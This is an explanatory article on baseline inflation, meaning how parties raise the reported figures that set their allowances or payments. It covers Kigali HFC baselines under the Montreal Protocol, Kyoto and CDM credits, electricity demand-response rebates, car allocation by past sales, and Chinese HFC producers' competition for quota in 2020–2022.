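# Baseline inflation: how parties raise the reported figures that set their allowances or payments

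## Baselines, allowances and payments in three environmental regimes

A baseline is the reference quantity used to set a party's later allowances, cuts or payments. Baseline inflation means raising it above the level it would have had if nothing had depended on it. Mali's case under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls gases harmful to the ozone layer, shows how much a baseline can matter to a party. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/13*, Mali reported that in 2024 it consumed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases) with the warming effect of 1,773,126 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than four times its limit of 399,935 tonnes. It then asked the other parties to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent, as recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The request does not show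 deceit, since a country whose early records had missed most of its imports would need to make the same one, and Mali gives incomplete records as its reason.

Negotiators who want to limit a substance usually base each party's allowance on its past production, consumption or emissions. The allowance is the amount the party may produce, consume or emit in a given period, and it is set as a percentage of the party's figure for an earlier year or run of years, called the baseline period. Negotiators could instead allot an equal amount to every person in the world or auction the rights. But governments usually have the baseline figures already, or can compile them from customs records. A 10 per cent cut for everyone also looks like equal treatment, even among parties that start from very different levels. And because the heaviest users start with the largest allowances, a baseline helps to win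 their consent, without which the agreement would achieve little.

The drawback is that a baseline rule gives a party a stake in the figures it reports about itself. Before the rule, nobody in a ministry had much reason to care whether the customs office recorded 50 tonnes or 80, but under the rule the higher figure can bring a larger allowance or payment.

### The Montreal Protocol and its HFC baselines

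Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it now has 198 parties. Of these, 147 are Article 5 parties, which have later deadlines and may receive money to help them comply. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes them as developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person per year when the treaty took effect for them.

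HFCs were a late addition to the Montreal Protocol. They replaced older refrigerants, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer and warm the climate. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but most are strong greenhouse gases. Air conditioning and refrigeration account for over 80 per cent of HFC consumption, according to Du Toit's *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (2023). In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs in steps, and ten years later 175 of them had ratified this Kigali Amendment.

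The treaty limits both production and consumption, and it gives both words a special meaning. In their basic form the definitions are:

- production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock
- consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is material that a factory turns entirely into other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat (the United Nations office that serves the treaty) totals HFCs in CO2-equivalent tonnes, multiplying each quantity by the gas's global warming potential before adding them up. One tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675 CO2-equivalent tonnes, and one tonne of HFC-134a as 1,430.

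Consumption in this sense counts HFCs when they enter a country's supply, not when they are used. If an importer brings in a cylinder in December and stores it, the full amount counts for that year, and nothing is added when a technician empties it into an air conditioner two years later. For a country that neither makes nor destroys HFCs, consumption equals imports minus exports, so its baseline is about as accurate as its customs records.

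The parties supply all these figures themselves. Under Article 7 of the treaty, each party must send its data to the Secretariat within nine months of the end of each year. For 2024, 197 of the 198 parties have done so, 170 of them on time, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Data for the baseline years are due within six months of a party's ratification. The Secretariat calculates production and consumption from these data, compares the results with the limits, and writes to any party that appears to have exceeded them.

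Cases that letters do not settle go to the Implementation Committee, a body of ten parties that also reviews requests for baseline revision, which is a formal change to baseline data already reported. The parties set it up in 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The committee makes recommendations, and the yearly Meeting of the Parties decides. The consequences are usually mild. For example, the parties invited Mali to send either a documented request for revision or a plan for returning to compliance, and agreed to keep treating it as a party in good standing, with international assistance, to the degree that it did so. The parties did not use the most severe class of measure available to them until 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea.

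An Article 5 party's baseline can affect its grants as well as its permitted tonnage. Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, whose Executive Committee approves grants to cover the extra costs that Article 5 parties incur in complying. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new contributions and the rest is carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reported. By then the Executive Committee had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, with funding totalling $174.5 million.

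The Kigali Amendment has three main formulas for consumption baselines. Each adds a share of the party's older HCFC baseline to its average HFC consumption, and each has its own timetable.

| Parties | Baseline | Allowance as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, group 1 (most developing countries) | Average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 + 65% of HCFC baseline | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
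| Article 5, group 2 | Average HFC consumption in 2024–2026 + 65% of HCFC baseline | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |
| Most developed countries | Average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 + 15% of HCFC baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |

The treaty text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), has parallel formulas for parties that produce HFCs. It also allows some developed parties to count 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline and start with smaller cuts. An industry overview, *Kigali Amendment*, lists these parties as Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Group 2 consists of ten countries with very hot climates, including India, Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

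Mali is in group 1, so its allowance until 2028 equals its baseline of 399,935 CO2-equivalent tonnes. About 79,600 tonnes of that is the average of the figures it had reported for the three baseline years (81,130, 50,780 and 106,988). The HCFC term adds the other 320,300 or so.

The baseline years in the table matter as much as the percentages. When the delegates finished their work in October 2016, developed countries could no longer change their consumption in their baseline years, 2011–2013. The baseline years of the Article 5 parties were all still to come, and those of group 2 end only on 31 December 2026.

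### Kyoto allowances and CDM credits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the same device to greenhouse gases, though only developed countries and the former Soviet bloc took on limits. For the five years 2008–2012, each of these countries had allowances equal to five times an agreed percentage of its emissions in a base year, 1990 for most. Countries could sell allowances they did not need. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had dropped steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry, which left both with allowances far above their actual emissions. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because no climate policy had produced it.

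Developing countries had no Kyoto limit, but projects there could earn credits through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A project's credits roughly equalled its baseline emissions minus its actual emissions once running, with one credit per tonne of CO2 equivalent. The baseline was an estimate of what would have happened without the project, so it could not be looked up in customs records. Developed countries could count the credits towards their own limits. A CDM baseline that was too high therefore gave the project too many credits and let the buyer emit gas that no real cut had offset.

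### Four routes to a high baseline

A party can raise its baseline while reporting accurate figures if it produces or imports more during the baseline period than it otherwise would. The Montreal Protocol makes this easier because its definition of consumption includes chemicals that are stockpiled rather than used. But the party has to know, or at least guess, the rule before the period ends. Developed countries had no such chance at Kigali, whereas the Article 5 parties had more than three years' notice.

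A party can raise its reported figures without any extra activity, either by reporting too much at the outset or by seeking a revision later. Revisions can also make the record more accurate, which is the purpose of the procedure. In July 2026, the Implementation Committee considered five requests to revise HFC baselines. Armenia, Mali and Somalia sought increases, Belize sought a decrease, and the Committee deferred South Africa's case.

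Accurate data can still produce a high baseline, because negotiators may agree on a formula that gives parties more than they are likely to need. They also bargain over which years the formula uses. During the Kigali talks, India considered moving its proposed baseline years from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026 as its side of an exchange, according to *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. This was a real concession, because a country whose HFC consumption is growing fast gets a higher baseline from later years. The treaty now uses 2024–2026 for group 2.

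Payment per tonne of waste destroyed works differently, because the party gains from having waste to destroy. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a by-product and very strong greenhouse gas, and the CDM gave them credits for destroying it. If destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earns more than it costs to make and destroy that tonne, a factory has a reason to produce more.

### Inflation, error and generosity

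A baseline is inflated if it is higher than the one the party would have had without the incentive. Nobody observes that second baseline. A truthfully reported baseline can be inflated, as when an importer stocks up to raise it, and the importer may have broken no rule. A baseline that is far too high because of a mistake is not inflated if the party would have made the same mistake without the incentive.

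Belize made one of those mistakes when it applied unit conversion factors wrongly and reported 1,137,903 CO2-equivalent tonnes of HFC consumption for 2021. Its officials later checked the invoices and import licences and arrived at 112,035. Belize itself asked for the correction, which would lower its baseline by 67 per cent and seems to offer it no gain in allowances. Zambia's error was in its annual data for 2024, where it had counted refrigerant mixtures and then counted their components again.

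A generous baseline, by contrast, rests on accurate data but exceeds a party's likely needs because of the agreed formula or later events such as the Soviet industrial collapse. A single baseline can be both generous and inflated, since a party could inflate the HFC term of a formula that was already generous.

Telling them apart starts with the documents. A party that wants a revision must explain why the old figures were wrong and why the new ones are right, with support such as licences, shipping and customs papers, and survey reports. Belize sent licences and invoices, and the Secretariat's reconciliation matched Belize's new totals. Mali sent only signed declarations from importers, which the Committee found insufficient. Trading partners' records also help, though exporters identify their trading partners more fully than importers do. For 2024, exporting parties named the destination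 of 99 per cent of their exports by weight, while importing parties named the source of only 72 per cent of their imports.

Good paperwork can establish that an import figure is accurate, but not whether the imports would have happened anyway or were arranged to raise the baseline, since both kinds leave genuine invoices. Telling them apart requires looking at timing and comparable cases. Suppose a country's imports double in the baseline years and halve the year after, while the number of air conditioners in use grows steadily and warehouses fill up. If similar countries with other baseline years show no similar rise and fall, the incentive is the most likely explanation.

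The corrections that parties volunteer are a biased sample of their errors. Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia and Uganda all revised their reported HFC consumption for 2024 downwards, and all four thereby came within their limits, Eritrea with four tonnes to spare. Each correction may well be right. Still, a party over its limit has a reason to hunt for mistakes that a party under it lacks, and errors that happen to favour a party can sit in the record for years. (Belize is a welcome exception.)

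Consumption above the baseline can also have several causes. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee that 14 of 122 countries with usable data had reported HFC consumption above their baselines (EIA 2025). Some may have kept poor records in the baseline years, and others may simply have grown. The COVID-19 pandemic, which coincided with the 2020–2022 baseline years, may also have left some baselines too low. The parties have deferred judgement on Saint Lucia's excess under a decision about the pandemic's effect on HFC baselines.

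A generous formula should produce a lasting gap between allowances and consumption across the whole group of parties that share it, but such a gap can also have other causes. The European Union's HFC consumption was about 43 per cent of its Kigali limit in 2023, but the EU also has its own, stricter law on these gases, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the formula. Records of the negotiations would help explain the gap if they show what the parties expected to need when they agreed on the percentages.

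Intent is the hardest thing to establish. A temporary rise in reported figures during the baseline years, however well timed, supports only the claim that a party responded to an incentive. The claim that it lied requires evidence, such as an internal message, a forged invoice or an admission, that somebody knew the true figure and reported a different one.

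## How much an inflated baseline is worth

A party bears the cost of an extra reported tonne once, in the baseline year, but that tonne adds to its allowance in every later year the agreement covers. The party can work out whether inflating its baseline is worthwhile with a short calculation.

Suppose the baseline is the average of a party's figures over n years. One extra unit in one of those years raises the average by 1/n. If the party may use a share s(t) of its baseline in year t, its allowance for that year rises by s(t)/n. Multiplying by the price p(t) of a unit of allowance turns this into money, and a discount factor d(t) reduces money that arrives later to what it is worth today. So:

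- value of one extra reported unit = (1/n) × the sum, over all later years, of d(t) × s(t) × p(t)
- inflation pays if this value > net cost of the extra unit + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Where parties do not trade allowances, p(t) is what one more unit would save or earn the party that year, such as an importer's profit on another tonne of refrigerant. A party with allowances to spare gains nothing from another one, so its p(t) is zero.

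### The Kigali schedule

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* gives 2020–2022 as the baseline years for Kigali's group 1. If a country in the group imports an extra tonne (CO2-equivalent) in each of those years, its baseline rises by one tonne and its allowances rise as shown in the table. The last two columns assume a constant allowance price and discount all amounts to 2021. For example, at a 10 per cent discount rate, one tonne a year in 2035–2039 is worth 1.10 tonnes in 2021. Allowances in those years are 70 per cent of the baseline, so the extra allowances are worth 0.77 tonnes.

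| Years | Share of baseline | Extra allowance, tonnes | Discounted at 5% a year | Discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 5.0 | 3.93 | 3.13 |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 5.4 | 3.25 | 2.01 |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.61 | 0.77 |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Total | | 16.4 | 9.68 | 6.25 |

Three extra tonnes bring 16.4 tonnes of allowance by 2044, or about 5.5 for each. From 2045 the country keeps 20 per cent of its baseline indefinitely, which adds another two tonnes per decade. Group 2's schedule brings 16 tonnes by 2046. The schedule for most developed countries would have brought only 9.4 tonnes by 2035, had they been able to exploit it.

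The treaty counts HFCs by their warming effect, so the value of an inflated baseline also depends on the gas. A country that pads its baseline with three tonnes of HFC-134a and later switches to HFC-32, which counts for less than half as much per tonne, can import about 35 extra tonnes of HFC-32.

Discounting removes much of the gain because much of it comes late. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, each extra tonne returns about 3.2 tonnes' worth of allowance, and at 10 per cent about 2.1. At 10 per cent, ignoring penalties, an extra tonne is profitable if the party expects an allowance to be worth more than about half of what the tonne costs.

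A price of zero in the early years can remove even more. The HCFC part of the formula can leave a country with room to spare at first. If the limit starts to bind only in 2035, the three tonnes bring 6 useful tonnes instead of 16.4, and at a 10 per cent discount rate those are worth about 1.1. The country would have paid for three tonnes to get the value of one. (Mali is at the other extreme. It was over its limit in 2024, so a higher baseline would have been useful at once.)

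A longer baseline period lowers the return on each extra tonne. With six baseline years instead of three, one extra tonne in one year would return 2.7 tonnes, and with a single baseline year it would return all 16.4. Uncertainty about the rule also lowers the expected return. A party that sees a one-in-five chance that negotiators will pick a given three-year period can expect about 1.1 tonnes for each extra tonne, before discounting.

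A ceiling can also eliminate the return from inflating a baseline. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (Kerr, 1995) describes the Montreal Protocol's older rule for CFCs, the first refrigerants it controlled. The rule froze developing countries' consumption at their 1995–1997 average or at 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The parties agreed to it in 1990, so countries had years of notice, but a country already at 0.3 kilograms per person had nothing to gain from consuming more.

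### Paper tonnes and real tonnes

The cost of adding a tonne to the baseline depends on whether that tonne exists. A tonne that exists only on paper costs almost nothing, so only the expected penalty deters the party. Suppose inspectors catch one false tonne in ten and cancel the allowances it earned. To make false reporting unprofitable on average under the group 1 schedule, the fine per false tonne would have to exceed 49 times the price of an allowance without discounting, or about 19 times at a 10 per cent discount rate. The usual response under the Montreal Protocol is a request for an explanation and a plan, which is a far weaker penalty than such a fine.

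Lying about a baseline also has no obvious limit. In *Demand Response*, Astier and Léautier (2021) study electricity customers who earn rebates for using less than a baseline. They find that a customer who can misreport for free, and who does not mind risk, claims the highest baseline possible. A customer who can raise the baseline only by using more power stops where the cost of the next unit equals the gain from it. Presumably a bigger lie is also easier to catch, which would limit how much customers misreport.

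When a party inflates its baseline with real tonnes, the expected penalty is close to zero because the report is true, but the party has to pay for the tonnes. The relevant figure is the net cost, which is what the party pays minus what the tonnes are worth to it. A producer that makes gas it cannot sell bears the whole cost of production. An importer that buys a tonne in 2022 and sells it in 2025 mostly pays for storage and interest, and the sale uses none of its 2025 allowance because the gas counted when it arrived. An importer that expects a shortage might therefore stock up even if doing so had no effect on its baseline, and the gas it would have bought anyway is not baseline inflation.

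### Baselines that move

The treaty formula also applies in electricity markets, with a rebate in place of the allowance price. Power companies often pay customers a rebate for using less on days when the grid is under strain. They measure the cut against a baseline, commonly the customer's average use on recent ordinary days, so a customer can earn more by using more on ordinary days. Ellman and Xiao (2019) prove in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines* that an extra unit used on an ordinary day is worth M × r / N, where r is the rebate per unit, N is the number of days in the average, and M is the expected number of strained days whose baselines will include that ordinary day. Their proof assumes that the baseline is a plain average and that customers pay a charge when they exceed it.

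They also simulated a customer in a programme like one run by the utility Consolidated Edison, with a rebate of $3 per kilowatt-hour and about three strained days in a 150-day season. A customer who could not raise the baseline cut 6 kilowatt-hours over the season and received $18. A customer who could raise it by using more on ordinary days made the same real cut but received $27, because the cut was measured as 9 kilowatt-hours. This raised the utility's cost per unit actually saved by half, or by 70 per cent when the customer could predict the strained days better.

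The formula explains this pattern. With a 2 per cent chance of strain on any given day, an extra kilowatt-hour on an ordinary day is worth about six cents. That is more than the two cents the simulated customer loses by charging a battery, but less than the 20 cents it costs to run extra appliances. If tomorrow is likely to be a strained day, running the appliances becomes worthwhile too.

Those six cents hardly depend on N, because each day in a ten-day average counts half as much as in a five-day average but stays in it twice as long. So a longer baseline period weakens the incentive to inflate under Kigali, which fixes the baseline once, but barely changes it when the baseline rolls forward.

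*Incentive effects of paying demand response in wholesale electricity markets* (Chao and DePillis, 2013) models the effect on the market as a whole. In the model, the payment leads customers to raise peak consumption that was already excessive, and then to cut too deeply when the utility calls for a reduction. This result holds under several baseline designs, but it weakens or disappears if each customer's baseline is a fixed share of a large group's consumption, which no single customer can change much. In *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, Chen and Zhu studied steel producers in Taiwan that bid for such payments, and found that ignoring the firms' strategic bidding overstates the electricity saved by at least 50 per cent.

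### Rivals for a fixed total

In these electricity schemes one customer's higher baseline takes nothing from the others, but a car dealer's higher sales can take cars from other dealers. Most car makers allocate scarce models by a rule called turn-and-earn, under which a dealer earns a vehicle in the next period by selling ("turning") one in this period. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, model the rule with one supplier, two identical dealers and two periods. The dealers do not compete for customers, and the supplier's capacity and wholesale price stay fixed once chosen. Demand is low in the first period. If it is high in the second, there may not be enough cars for both dealers. The supplier takes the difference between the dealers' first-period sales, reserves that many cars for the dealer that sold more, and splits the rest equally. When cars are short,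 an extra sale in the first period therefore gets a dealer half a car more in the second.

When capacity is enough for low demand but too small for high demand, each dealer sells more in the first period than would maximise that period's profit. As long as capacity allows, the excess is:

- extra sales per dealer = ¼ × probability of high demand × (what both dealers together would want to sell at high demand − capacity)

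If there is a 50% chance of high demand, and the two dealers would then want 80 cars when the supplier can make only 50, each sells 3.75 cars too many. Any chance of a shortage, however small, leads dealers to sell too many, because one more sale near the most profitable level costs a dealer almost nothing and may bring a better allocation. The same is likely true of a country or firm that pads its baseline with real output, since the first few extra tonnes cost it little.

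Neither dealer gets ahead, since both do the same thing. Each gets half the capacity, as under a fixed equal split, but has given up some first-period profit. Cachon and Lariviere prove that, for a given price and capacity, turn-and-earn never makes the dealers better off or the supplier worse off than fixed shares would. If the supplier can also choose the price and capacity, the dealers can gain too. They did in 4 of the 36 numerical scenarios, because the supplier built more capacity, lowered its price or did both. The dealers also stay level partly because the game has only two periods. Lariviere and Lu (2012), in *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon*, find that one dealer can take the lead in a longer game, although a spell of very low demand can wipe the lead out.

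Under the Kigali Amendment, each party's baseline depends on its own reported figures, so padding by one party does not cancel out padding by another. If every party adds a tonne to its figures, every party gets a larger allowance and the world's permitted consumption grows, which harms the climate.

Stockpiling also works differently for car dealers, because a car in stock does not count as a sale. A dealer that is short of cars must choose between selling now to earn a better allocation and saving cars for a better market. Cachon and Lariviere find that when capacity is very tight, turn-and-earn pushes dealers to sell too many cars in the weak period, which can reduce their profit and does not benefit the supplier. An HFC importer doesn't face this choice, because gas in its warehouse counts as consumption.

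### Allowances based on recent emissions

Whether the total is fixed or open also matters for emissions trading. Before the European Union started its carbon market in 2005, economists worried about grandfathering, which gives firms free allowances based on their past emissions. If each new round of allowances were based on more recent emissions, a firm could get a larger share later by emitting more now.

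Lange and Böhringer (2003) examined this with a two-period model in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*. In a small trading system that takes its allowance price from a larger market, a firm's second-period allowances under the best rule do not depend on anything it did in the first period. In a closed system, where the price depends on its own firms' demand, the best rule can give each firm allowances in proportion to its first-period emissions, plus an amount the firm cannot influence, but the allocation still cannot depend on past output.

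Rewarding emissions can be harmless if the total number of allowances is fixed. Suppose each tonne a firm emits today earns it future allowances worth €6. Every firm is then willing to pay €6 more for the right to emit today. With a fixed total, the price rises by €6, the net cost of emitting is unchanged, and nobody emits more. If the price is instead set outside the system, it doesn't change and emissions rise. The treaty set no limit on group 1's HFCs in Kigali's baseline years, so the case without a fixed total seems the better guide.

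Allowances based on output have the drawback of subsidising extra production. But Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances*, find that when the allowance price is set externally, basing allowances on output protects production and jobs in energy-intensive industries at a much lower cost than basing them on emissions. Allowances based on emissions also subsidise output, and they make polluting cheaper too.

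### The ratchet effect

The incentive is reversed when a high figure brings a heavier obligation instead of a larger allowance or payment. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyses an enterprise whose planners use its current performance to set its future targets. Doing better brings a higher reward now but harder targets later, so the enterprise has a reason to hold back. The arithmetic resembles that of a baseline, with the opposite sign.

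Whether a party keeps its recorded figures low or high thus depends on how they will be used. A factory manager with production targets keeps output down, while a factory that expects its next emission limit to depend on its current emissions keeps emissions up. If "performance" means cutting emissions, the second factory also shows a ratchet effect, because it puts off cuts that would bring it a tighter limit.

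Evidence on the ordinary ratchet effect suggests that its strength depends heavily on the setting. In the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), labour market competition nearly eliminated an otherwise substantial effect. A worker who can leave has less to fear from an employer who raises the target. Among car dealers, by contrast, competition for scarce vehicles causes the overselling. The effect is also hard to measure outside the laboratory. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) shows that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

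### When the state and its firms want different things

So far, "party" has meant a single decision-maker. In a treaty, the state receives the allowance, while firms do most of the producing and importing. Whether firms share the state's interest in a high baseline depends on how it divides the allowance.

Suppose a country has two firms that each import 50 tonnes a year. One of them adds 10 tonnes to its reported imports in every year that counts towards the baseline, and the national allowance equals 100 per cent of the national baseline.

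| How the state divides the allowance | National allowance | Firm that added 10 | Other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By imports in the same years that set the national baseline | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| By recent imports, after the national baseline is final | 100 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| By older records, while the national baseline is still open | 110 | 55 | 55 |

When the same years set both the national baseline and firms' quotas, a firm that inflates its figures keeps the whole gain and other firms lose nothing. Firms that expect this rule will pad the national baseline for their own reasons, without encouragement from the state. China's quotas for HFC producers raise this possibility.

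Once the national baseline is final, extra imports no longer benefit the country, but a firm can still use them to take quota from its rival. The car dealers are in the same situation. If the second firm also adds 10 tonnes, both are back at 50 and have paid for the extra gas.

With older records, by contrast, the country gains the full 10 tonnes, but the firm that paid for them gets only half. If the state auctions the allowance, the firm gets only what it can buy at the market price. A government that wanted a higher baseline would then have to pay firms to import more, or alter the figures itself.

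The EU's carbon market made the two levels of decision explicit. Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *Efficiency, compensation, and discrimination*, explain that each member state had to draw up a plan that set a total for the covered installations and a rule for dividing free allowances among them. A state could therefore be generous to its industry as a whole while its firms competed for shares of the total.

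Firms can also lower a national baseline. An importer that pays duty by weight has a reason to declare less gas than it brings in. If it doesn't expect its declarations to earn it a quota, it has little reason to care how they affect the country's allowance twenty years later.

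## Raising real output while the baseline is being measured

A party can inflate its baseline by raising real output only if it knows or guesses which years will count. Producers of CFCs, the older refrigerants, had to guess in the mid-1980s, but Chinese makers of HFCs in 2020 did not have to because the Kigali Amendment had already named the years.

### CFC producers before 1987

The Montreal Protocol originally measured its cuts in CFCs from each country's 1986 level. World production of CFCs shrank by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987. Talks on an ozone convention had begun in 1982. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) examines whether producers raised output because they expected a treaty.

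Producers in the United States, Japan and six European countries (Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Greece and Belgium) reported their output in confidence to an industry study, which released only the total. The US government published American output separately from 1958. Subtracting it from the total leaves a "rest of the world" that is mostly Western Europe and Japan. The analysis therefore has only two players and 30 years of data, 1958 to 1987, for CFC-11 and CFC-12 combined.

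In the model, each player chooses its output in the light of the other's:

- US output = constant + a × rest-of-world output + b × oil price + c × US GDP
- rest-of-world output = constant + d × US output + e × oil price + f × rest-of-world GDP

The oil price stands for the cost of production and GDP for demand. The coefficients a and d measure how many extra tonnes one player makes when the other makes one more, and they may differ between three periods. The first ends in 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their work on CFCs and the ozone layer. The last, 1983–1987, covers the years leading up to the treaty. Because each player's output depends on the other's, the study estimates both equations together and uses energy consumption to help predict output. If producers were building up a baseline, their response to each other's output should be stronger in the last period.

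| Period | Extra US tonnes per extra tonne elsewhere | Extra tonnes elsewhere per extra US tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers restrained output, while the others increased it. For both groups, the two later periods differ from the first at the 1 per cent significance level. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate the net effect at about 200,000 extra tonnes of CFCs over the four years before the treaty, or roughly 1 per cent of all CFCs ever made.

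The table doesn't support the 200,000-tonne figure very well. That figure measures the difference between the first period and the last, but nearly all of the change came between the first and the second, before the talks had made much progress. The response outside the United States rose by 0.63 in 1975–1982 and by only another 0.09 in 1983–1987. The study offers a simpler reason for the early change. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and foreign producers moved into markets that American firms had held, which could have happened even if no treaty had been expected.

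The coefficients also look odd together. In the last period, one more American tonne brings 1.78 tonnes elsewhere, which bring another 1.03 American tonnes, and so on without end. Real producers can't behave like that. More likely, both series were responding to a common cause, such as growth in demand that GDP measures poorly.

Timing is another difficulty, because only 1986 ended up counting and nobody could have known that in 1983. Industry groups on both sides of the Atlantic resisted controls until late 1986. The last period also includes 1987, when extra output could no longer raise a 1986 baseline.

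The study acknowledges several limits. The sample is small, a standard check for correlated errors was inconclusive, and there are no plant-level data. Without those data, as Auffhammer and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether European producers raised output "in actuality or on paper". The results are compatible with producers preparing for a treaty but don't show that they did so, and the figure of 200,000 tonnes is little better than a guess.

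Other research on the same years has had worse data problems. In 1997 Murdoch and Sandler argued that richer countries had cut their CFC emissions more in the run-up to the treaty, as one would expect if the cuts were voluntary. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that this influential analysis relied on largely imputed emissions data, in which missing values had been estimated. The imputed figures overstated the cuts compared with those countries had reported to the United Nations, and the imputation seems to have produced the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported data, the results did not support the link. Auffhammer and colleagues used production figures from other sources, so their study doesn't have this flaw.

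### Naming the years in advance

In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed, in *Decision XIX/6*, to phase out HCFCs faster and chose the average of 2009 and 2010 as the baseline for developing countries, so producers there knew in advance which years would count. Those countries had to freeze production and consumption at the baseline in 2013 and cut them to 10 per cent below it in 2015, 35 per cent below in 2020 and 67.5 per cent below in 2025. A country that added a tonne in each baseline year would gain a total of about 11.4 tonnes of allowance by the end of 2029, or 5.7 for each extra tonne, slightly more than under the Kigali Amendment.

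The decision also directed the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to help countries survey their HCFC use, as a priority, so that the baseline data would be more reliable. This makes the figures for 2009 and 2010 hard to interpret, because a survey that finds unrecorded imports raises the reported figure even if nobody inflated it, in the same years when inflating it would be advantageous. How far producers responded to the incentive is an open question.

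Any extra HCFCs from those two years still raise the country's HFC allowance today, because the Kigali formula includes an HCFC term. No one could have planned for this effect in 2009.

In Kigali the parties again chose years that had not yet happened. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency based American firms' 2024 allowances on each firm's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, according to the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. Those years were over before Congress passed the underlying law in December 2020, so an importer could not enlarge its share by buying extra gas in 2021.

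### China's refrigerant makers in 2020–2022

China accounted for about 85 per cent of the world's reported HFC production in 2024, so its baseline matters more than any other. China is in group 1, and the environment ministry's *Plan for Setting and Allocating Total HFC Quotas for 2024* (draft for comment) applies the treaty formula to 2020–2022. The ministry planned to give quotas to producers and importers, but not to users or exporters for the time being.

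Firms expected their own shares to depend on the same three years as the national baseline. In *Reference period for third-generation refrigerant quotas ends*, a Chinese brokerage report, Wang and Wang (2023) explain that HFC production quotas use 2020–2022 as their reference period, and that firms competing for them often cut prices. Such a rule gives firms their own reason to inflate the national baseline.

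The financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported that from 2020 to 2022 the main HFC producers fought for sales almost regardless of cost to get more quota. A manager at Juhua, China's largest HFC producer, told the paper that these had been the industry's least profitable years. Securities Times wrote that for three years firms lost money on every tonne they made.

Chinese firms began adding HFC capacity before the baseline years. Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024), in *Refrigerants*, report that capacity grew markedly from 2018 to 2022 as firms sought larger quotas. A new plant takes time to build, so a firm that wanted high output in 2020 had to start early. A brokerage note, *Juhua (600160)* (2022), written while firms were still competing for quota, describes them adding capacity and running their plants hard despite weak demand from car makers and the housing market. By then the industry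 was losing money overall on HFC-32 and HFC-134a, two of its main products. In March 2022 an appliance-industry magazine, *Supplier Information* (电器供应商情, 2022), predicted another year of price cutting in HFC-32 because 2022 was the last year that would count toward the baseline.

This is much better evidence of motive than anything in the CFC study, because it comes from people close to the trade, some of them writing before anyone knew the outcome. It has a weakness, though. Many of these writers were brokers recommending shares in the companies concerned, and "they are losing money now to win quota" is a far more attractive story for an investor than "they built too many plants". The losses may also have been less general than the story suggests. The same issue of the appliance magazine reported that the leading fluorochemical firms had left their 2020 losses behind and grown strongly in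 2021. (Such firms sell many products besides refrigerants, so both accounts could be true.)

### Demand, the pandemic and exports

Demand for HFCs was growing over the longer run. Chinese air-conditioner makers switched rapidly to HFC-32 in the years up to 2022, which would have raised output of that gas under any quota rule. Atmospheric observations also point to growing use, since gas mostly leaks after it has left the warehouse. Xiaoyi Hu and colleagues found that China's emissions of three other HFCs had risen to the equivalent of 206.4 million tonnes of CO2 in 2022, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. Growing demand can explain some of the output, but it normally lifts prices, so it can't explain why these prices fell below cost.

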